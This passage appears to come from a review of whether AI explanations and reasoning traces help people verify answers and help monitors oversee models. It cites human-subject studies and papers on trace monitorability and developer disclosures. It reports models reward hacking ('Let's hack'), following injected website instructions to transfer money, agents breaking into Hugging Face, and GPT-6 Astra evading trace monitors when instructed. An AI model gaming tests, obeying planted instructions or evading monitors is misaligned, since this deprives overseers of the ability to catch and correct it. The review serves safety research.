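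Experiments can test whether people can use a path to catch a wrong answer. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, studied systems trained on HotpotQA. They found that a system could give the right answer and mark one of the two gold sentences, but omit the sentence containing the answer. Its explanation would have an F1 of 0.5 but be useless for checking.

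They compared an existing system with two modified versions. One version selects sentences first and blanks out its representations of the others before it answers. The other has an extra penalty in training for answers and explanations that don't go together. To measure whether the explanation contains the answer, they propose

LocA = I / (A + O)

where *A* is the number of answers, *I* the number found inside the marked sentences and *O* the number found in the text outside them. For the existing system, that is 67.5 / (100 + 11.6), or about 60%.

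Forty people each saw 25 questions with either one system's answers and explanations or the gold ones, and judged whether each answer was correct. The last two columns show the change from the existing system.

| System | Joint F1 (%) | LocA (%) | Correct judgements | Wrong answers taken for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 52.5 | 60.5 | – | – |
| Selects sentences first | 50.7 | 70.6 | +9.2% | −9.3% |
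| Extra penalty in training | 49.7 | 67.9 | +10.8% | −6.4% |

People judged the existing system's answers worst, although it had the highest joint F1. The version with the extra penalty marked more sentences than needed, which lowered its precision. But it left out fewer gold sentences, and a missing sentence is presumably worse than an extra one for someone checking an answer.

Schuff and colleagues conclude that F1 is unsuitable for measuring how well a system explains itself, and that their own scores predict users' behaviour better. Their comparison is too weak to support these conclusions. Three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so even a random ranking has a one in three chance of matching or exactly reversing the users' ranking. The systems also gave different answers, and some wrong answers are easier to spot than others. The study does show that a higher F1 need not mean that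 users can check the answers better.

### Spotting wrong answers

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger experiment, with seven groups of 75 crowd workers. Each worker saw or heard a system's answers to 40 factual questions and accepted or rejected each one. Half the answers were wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

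Workers made the right decision 57.2% of the time when they were given only the answer, and 68.1% when they also heard how confident the system was. Adding the sentence that contained the answer raised this to 75.6% in speech and 74.7% on screen. A whole paragraph did slightly better on screen (77.6%) but worse in speech (70.4%), where listeners can't skip back.

Evidence therefore helped more than a confidence score did. Workers who saw the full paragraph still accepted 30% of the wrong answers, compared with 40% for those who saw only the confidence score. The task was also easier than real use in one respect, because González and colleagues had removed questions where the answer was right but the explanation didn't justify it.

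Most of the errors came from skipping the checks. Between 60% and 65% involved an explanation that sounded plausible but didn't answer the question. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua and cited a sentence describing him as a Portuguese priest and friar. That sentence doesn't mention adoption, so it isn't enough to support the answer. Another 30% to 35% came from words shared by the question and the cited sentence. When asked how many teams are in baseball's National League, the system answered 30 and cited a sentence about the 30 teams that play in the National League and the American League, "with 15 teams in each league". Many workers accepted this answer even though the correct one was on the screen.

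People were also poor judges of what helped them. In every group shown a confidence score or an explanation, at least 80% of the workers found the information helpful. That share varied little between most groups, even though the groups' accuracy differed.

Lamm and colleagues ran a similar test for QED, with 50 right and 50 wrong answers. They wrote the explanations by hand to imitate a system that reasons in QED's steps, so the test shows how well such explanations could work at best. González and colleagues describe the improvement as marginal.

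### When the explanation is convincing and wrong

The systems in those studies quoted their sources, but a language model can also write an argument in its own words, which may misstate the source. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers to each judge whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a game in which people write statements to fool one another, and checking each claim required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

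One group saw only the claim. A second saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had retrieved, and a third saw a verdict and short explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from the same paragraphs. A fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim, and a fifth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often participants judged a claim correctly when ChatGPT was right and when it was wrong.

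| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right (%) | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79 | 54 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73 | 56 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87 | 43 |

Overall, people did about as well with the explanation (74%) as with the paragraphs (73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw no evidence. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they apparently didn't notice the errors.

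A reader who sees only the explanation can check whether it is internally consistent but not whether the source supports it. Participants' comments are consistent with this. The most common reason they gave for rejecting a wrong explanation (41%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. But an explanation can include a false fact without contradicting itself. When ChatGPT argued for a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it wrote that he ranks third in career wins, when he ranks fifth. A reader would have to look at the source to catch that error.

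The model in this study is old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes of this kind, but people haven't necessarily become better at telling a sound argument from an unsound one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Across several frontier models, arguing against the theory was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for it, and participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. However, arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction undid the effect of the false arguments. These were conversations meant to persuade, not reasoning traces,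 but they are a reason to doubt that readers can judge a reasoning path by how convincing it is.

### Do explanations help only when they allow verification?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They consider the explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant to this purpose, though useful for repairing a model or predicting how it will perform elsewhere.

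In their example, a program claims that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person must trust the program or solve the maze themselves. If the program draws the route, they can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. They can do this regardless of how the program found the route.

Their standard is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the program together do better than either would alone. They list 29 earlier experiments. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, the person and program met this standard. In another 21, they did not. In the remaining three, the pair met it, but people did just as well with the program's confidence score and no explanation.

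The split is very clean, perhaps partly because Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves after the results were known. They also write that verifiability is a matter of degree, which leaves room for judgement. They class one study of questions about long documents as not allowing verification and another as allowing it. The explanations in the second study were interactive, which may justify the difference, but a critic could fairly ask for a rule fixed in advance.

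The study by González and colleagues, one of the five, fits the thesis well because a quoted sentence lets people check a factual answer. Strictly, though, it doesn't show complementary performance, because no group answered the questions without the system's help. The experiment by Schuff and colleagues also fits, because people were better at judging answers when the explanation was more likely to contain them.

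The results of Si and colleagues support half of the thesis. ChatGPT's explanation alone gave people little to verify. Their accuracy with it was 74%, while accepting every verdict would have given them about 78%. But the group that also had the paragraphs could verify the explanation in most cases, and its accuracy on ChatGPT's mistakes was still only 43%. That was not significantly better than with the explanation alone, and somewhat lower than the 54% for people who had the paragraphs and no explanation. People don't necessarily verify an explanation just because they can, and reading a confident verdict first may make them less inclined to.

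An explanation can help users even if it doesn't let them verify the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks punctuation when its answer is wrong, which would help users a good deal because the marks work as a disguised confidence score. In practice, an explanation that contradicts itself may serve as the same kind of warning, as it did for some of Si and colleagues' participants. So the thesis works better as a rule of thumb about what to show people than as a strict condition.

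### The cost of checking

A path is worth checking only if that takes less effort than finding the answer another way. Let *s* be the time a person needs to answer the question unaided and *c* the time to check a path. If a share *q* of the paths fail the check, and the person then has to answer the question after all, checking saves time on average when

c + q × s < s, or c < (1 − q) × s

If a question takes ten minutes to answer and 30% of the paths fail, checking is worthwhile if it takes less than seven minutes, assuming the check catches every error. People spent one minute on ChatGPT's explanations, well under that limit, but mostly they were not checking. Those who also had the paragraphs took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people who had only the paragraphs.

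The two sentences that support the answer to the Watts question take seconds to read. A reasoning trace for a hard problem may run to 10,000 words, which takes about 40 minutes to read, not counting time spent checking sources. Much of it may be rechecking and abandoned attempts that the answer doesn't need. For someone who only wants to verify the answer, a short path with sources is more useful than the full trace, even if a model wrote that path afterwards. The full trace is more promising for learning how the model reached its answer.

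Some answers have no short path that proves them. Fok and Weld note that a drawn route can prove that a maze has a way through, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. The football question has the same problem, because its answer depended on there being only three field goals, and ruling out a fourth takes about as much work as answering the question.

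## Is a path useful for oversight if it is not fully faithful?

People who supervise a model read its reasoning to find out whether it cheated on a task, guessed, or obeyed an instruction planted in a web page, if possible before any harm occurs. Models write more text than anyone has time to read, so developers use monitors, which are programs that read the reasoning, often together with the model's actions, and flag suspicious cases.

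In hint tests, traces often left out things that swayed the answer. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for oversight, partly because they want different things from a trace.

### What an explanation would require

Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Using an automated search, they estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving traces presented them as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in medicine (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27). In their example, a self-driving car's vision system mistakes a cyclist for a static sign. If the trace reports "no obstacles ahead", engineers will look for the fault in the wrong place.

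Barez and colleagues consider a trace faithful only if its steps are sound by the standards of the subject, the answer depends on those steps, and the steps disclose everything relevant that influenced the answer. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It works out that the third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. If the prompt contained the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model might copy the 32 without saying where it came from. That trace would fail the first condition because the sum is wrong, and the third because it omits the source of the answer.

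This definition is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's. Under theirs, an accurate account of bad reasoning, such as picking the nearest birth date, is still faithful. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "faithful" means.

Barez and colleagues expect written reasoning to keep differing from a model's computation, because a network does many things in parallel while a text presents one step at a time. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined calculation with stored patterns for adding numbers of about that size. When it was asked how it got the answer, its explanation was the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying. It gave this explanation on request, so the example is weaker evidence about reasoning written before an answer. Zaman and Srivastava would reply that an account can leave things out without being false.

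Barez and colleagues' recommendations are milder than their paper's title. They want developers to keep using traces to communicate, but not to treat them as sufficient evidence of how a model works without further tests. They also discuss the view that a doctor can use a textbook explanation to verify a diagnosis even if the model reached the diagnosis another way. They accept that this can be useful, but worry that it encourages too much trust and could hide systematic errors. They allow that on hard tasks the trace may be part of the computation, which would be a reason to judge faithfulness task by task.

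### What a monitor needs

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) agree in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that traces are incomplete, but consider them valuable for oversight anyway. The 41 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, co-authored this paper and the one by Barez and colleagues, so the two positions must be closer than their titles suggest.

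Korbak and colleagues argue that a monitor might learn something from a trace because models can't do some hard tasks without writing out their reasoning, and tend to do so even when they don't need to.

The first reason applies to transformers, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. As with the two-hop questions, a result such as "John Lennon" can return to the first layer only if the model writes it down. If each layer can do one step, a model with *L* layers can do at most *L* steps in a row without writing, and

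longest chain of steps with n written tokens = n × L

A model with 100 layers would therefore need about 100 tokens for a task with 10,000 successive steps. (Real layers don't divide work this neatly.) Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently hard tasks, some of the reasoning has to pass through the trace. They expect people to be able to read it by default, because models learn to write from human language. But their argument doesn't guarantee that the text is readable or that it includes the part a supervisor would want to see.

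Training provides a further reason for optimism, because if the reward depends only on the final answer, training doesn't directly penalise a model for writing something incriminating in its trace. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and have written that they were transferring money because a website told them to. Traces have also helped researchers notice when a test was faulty or a model had memorised the answers. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how many of these successes occurred because the model needed to write out its reasoning, and how many because it was in the habit of doing so, which it could more easily lose.

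An explanation has to include everything important, whereas a monitor may need only one revealing sentence. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1,000 of 100,000 runs, and a monitor reading the traces catches 400 of these. It also raises a false alarm in 99 of the 99,000 harmless runs. These numbers are invented, but they give

P(misbehaviour, if flagged) = 400 / (400 + 99) ≈ 80%

P(misbehaviour, if not flagged) = 600 / (600 + 98,901) ≈ 0.6%

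Before reading a trace, the supervisor would have put the probability of misbehaviour at 1%. Most of the misbehaviour didn't show up in the traces, but a flag is still strong evidence of it, while the absence of a flag is only weak evidence against it. The same applies to the Watts question. A trace that reads "there is only one date here, so that must be it" reveals the shortcut, but the model may have taken the shortcut even if its trace cites both sentences.

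Korbak and colleagues similarly argue that when a task doesn't require a model to write out its reasoning, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but doesn't by itself provide strong evidence of safety. They recommend monitoring only as an addition to other safety methods.

Korbak and colleagues also warn that monitorability may not last. Much more reinforcement learning could make traces drift away from ordinary language. Rewarding traces for looking acceptable could make them less informative, and new architectures might let models reason at length without writing. They want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. They make no recommendation on showing traces to users, because complaints about what users read could create pressure to make the traces look safe.

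### Who can see what

How well anyone can supervise a model also depends on their access to it. Li and colleagues, whose jury of language models accepted the false claim about null characters, distinguish four tiers of access. This table lists them, with a last column added to show who usually has each one.

| Tier | What an observer has | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Activations and other internal computation | The developer, and anyone who runs an open-weight model |
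| II | The raw trace | The same people, and some outside evaluators by agreement |
| III | A summarised or filtered trace | Many users of closed models |
| IV | An explanation written for an interface or report | Ordinary users |

Each step down the table can lose or distort information, so a result for raw traces doesn't show how well someone could supervise a model from summaries.

Davies and Bearman write that companies withhold raw traces because competitors could use them to train their own models, and because traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. However, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, received access to internal models and their raw traces for a pilot assessment in early 2026, and Google DeepMind has said that it may grant such access when an evaluation needs it. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders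 access to raw traces and to relevant details of the architecture, because nobody else can verify the companies' own results.

### A monitor that failed with the answer in hand

Li and colleagues use two case studies to argue that evidence of either faithfulness or monitorability doesn't establish the other.

In the first, an open-weight reasoning model called DeepSeek-14B analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. Li and colleagues fed the model's own text back to it and trained probes on its activations to detect whether the text identified a flaw, traced the flow of data or assessed whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. Given one text with such a step and one without, the probes scored the text with the step higher between 84% and 98% of the time. However, a classifier that used only the words did about as well, so the probes may have detected only the wording of the text. In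 170 of the 200 cases, the text also came from after the reasoning block, so these probes are weak evidence about the trace itself.

Changing the activations gave better evidence. Li and colleagues ablated the direction that a probe associates with identifying a flaw by setting it to its average value from other cases. The model changed its verdict on 15 of 59 pieces of code, compared with 5 to 11 when each of five random directions was ablated. Ablating the probe's direction also stopped the model from identifying a flaw in 13 of the 27 cases where it had done so before.

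This suggests that the verdict depends on something connected with the stated step, but the evidence is modest. The difference in verdicts narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). A program could read the verdicts both with and without the change in only 36 of the 59 cases, so it is unknown whether the verdict changed in the other 23. Li and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the traces were faithful.

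Next, they tested whether a monitor could judge the analyses. Three OpenAI models received the code, trace, final answer and reference answer, and voted as a jury on whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The table compares the jury's accuracy, measured against human labels, with the accuracy of calling every analysis correct. The jury also judged analyses from two other open-weight models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-70B.

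| Model that wrote the analyses | Jury, three labels | Jury, correct or not | Always "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

With three labels, the jury did worse than the fixed answer for all three models. It labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. When Li and colleagues required it to quote code as evidence for each condition of a flaw, it accepted almost no analyses as correct. Two people who judged DeepSeek-14B's analyses agreed moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.56), but the jury agreed only slightly with either of them (about 0.15).

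The jury would probably be more accurate on ordinary cases, because Li and colleagues deliberately included many that a monitor had gotten wrong. With only two labels, the jury scored above the fixed answer for every model, though not significantly. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 would probably be better monitors.

Still, the jury had everything it needed, including the reference answer, so missing information in the trace can't explain its errors. A developer who took the low score as a sign of unfaithful traces might make the traces longer or more explicit, even though the weak point was the monitor. The study is a less convincing example of a faithful trace that nobody could monitor, because it didn't establish that the traces were faithful and the human judges did fairly well.

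### A monitor that did not need the trace

The second case study used 398 exam questions and a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong choice. On a question about Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem, DeepSeek-14B correctly chose pilgrimages without the remark, but switched to the reconstruction of trade routes with it. It didn't switch when the user said they believed the wrong answer themselves. Across all the questions, the model gave the professor's answer 112 times, including 48 cases where it had answered correctly without the remark.

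GPT-5.4 then served as the monitor. It received the question, the trace, the model's answer and the answer key, and had to decide whether the remark had changed the answer. It was right in all 22 cases, including the 11 where the answer had changed. But the model had given the professor's answer in all 11 of those cases and the correct answer in the other 11. Anyone with the answer key could get a perfect score without reading the trace, so the result is no evidence that the trace helped.

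Li and colleagues also looked for a particular place in the network where the remark took effect. They patched activations from a run without the remark into a run with it, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct answer returned. If *m* is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the professor's, then

R = (m(patched) − m(hinted)) / (m(clean) − m(hinted))

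Suppose *m* is 2 without the remark, −1 with it, and 0.5 after patching. Then R = 1.5/3 = 0.5, so the patch restored half of the lost preference.

Seven tests compared R for changed answers with R for unchanged ones. Only a search across six layers and 24 token positions found places where patching restored more in the changed cases. The difference disappeared when the chosen places were patched together, and also when they were tested on new cases. A search of 144 places can easily produce a few promising ones by chance.

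The influence may be spread across the network, or the methods may have missed it. The traces may also have been faithful. In the cases selected for this analysis, 73% of the traces mentioned the professor, but Li and colleagues couldn't establish whether the mentions matched how the remark had influenced the model.

They propose that anyone making a claim about oversight should list the links it depends on and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. Their example is a university that audits a tutoring assistant for deference to authority. Based on the second study, the university could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases. It could only assume that the answers were based on the stated reasoning, because nobody tested that link. It should not present the trace to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answer. Even flagging swayed answers is a narrow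 use, because this monitor had an answer key, which the university wouldn't have for most questions students ask.

### What developers report

Davies and Bearman examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about monitorability, using documents published up to October 2026. They looked for five kinds of information: outside access, the readability of traces, faithfulness, how much harmful behaviour monitors catch, and how much reading the trace helps compared with watching only the model's actions. They rated all three companies' disclosures as full on the last kind and partial on the other four.

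Anthropic publishes a score for unfaithful thinking as part of an automated audit of its models' behaviour. OpenAI also reports evaluations of faithfulness, but defines and measures it differently. Google DeepMind doesn't systematically cover faithfulness in its safety reports, though it has published separate research on it. These results can't be used to rank the companies, and outsiders can't easily repeat them, because they rely largely on private tests.

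Davies and Bearman ask for several types of test. They also want companies to report results from before and after the later stages of training, so readers can see whether training made the traces less faithful.

The most direct way to measure whether a trace is useful for oversight is to compare a monitor that sees the trace and the actions with one that sees only the actions. If a monitor catches 60% of harmful cases from actions alone and 85% when it also has the trace, the trace adds 25 percentage points. In the study with the professor's remark, the trace would have added nothing. A trace can even make oversight worse, because a monitor may accept a model's argument that its actions are allowed, much as people accepted ChatGPT's wrong explanations.

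Less direct evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI said its trace monitoring would probably have caught the break-in if it had been running. This is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own judgement of what would have happened.

### The warning about GPT-6 Astra

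OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety document released with the model, as reporting "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Even monitors with the full context did significantly worse on Astra than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. According to Davies and Bearman, the card also states that Astra can do many more tasks without writing any trace.

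In its safety overview, OpenAI writes that models of GPT-6 Astra's class could evade its trace monitors under adversarial conditions. OpenAI says the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. It found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. A model's ability to evade a monitor on instruction doesn't show how often it would do so unprompted. However, a 9 September change to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

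These findings fit the argument by Korbak and colleagues. As a model becomes able to do more without writing, fewer tasks require its reasoning to pass through the trace. Davies and Bearman mention press reports, which OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed, that Astra uses a looped transformer. This design lets a model do more reasoning without its trace. If the reports are right, each token Astra writes allows more than *L* steps, so a given task needs fewer written tokens.

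The other companies' reports are mixed. Google DeepMind says its Gemini 4 Argon is more challenging to monitor than past models, but also describes its traces as legible and informative. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. Some newer models are also better at controlling the content of their traces when told to, which makes it riskier to assume that the traces are candid, though it doesn't make them unfaithful.

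Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to publish such results and weigh them in release decisions. OpenAI published them, drew considerable criticism, and released Astra anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that concern for reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.
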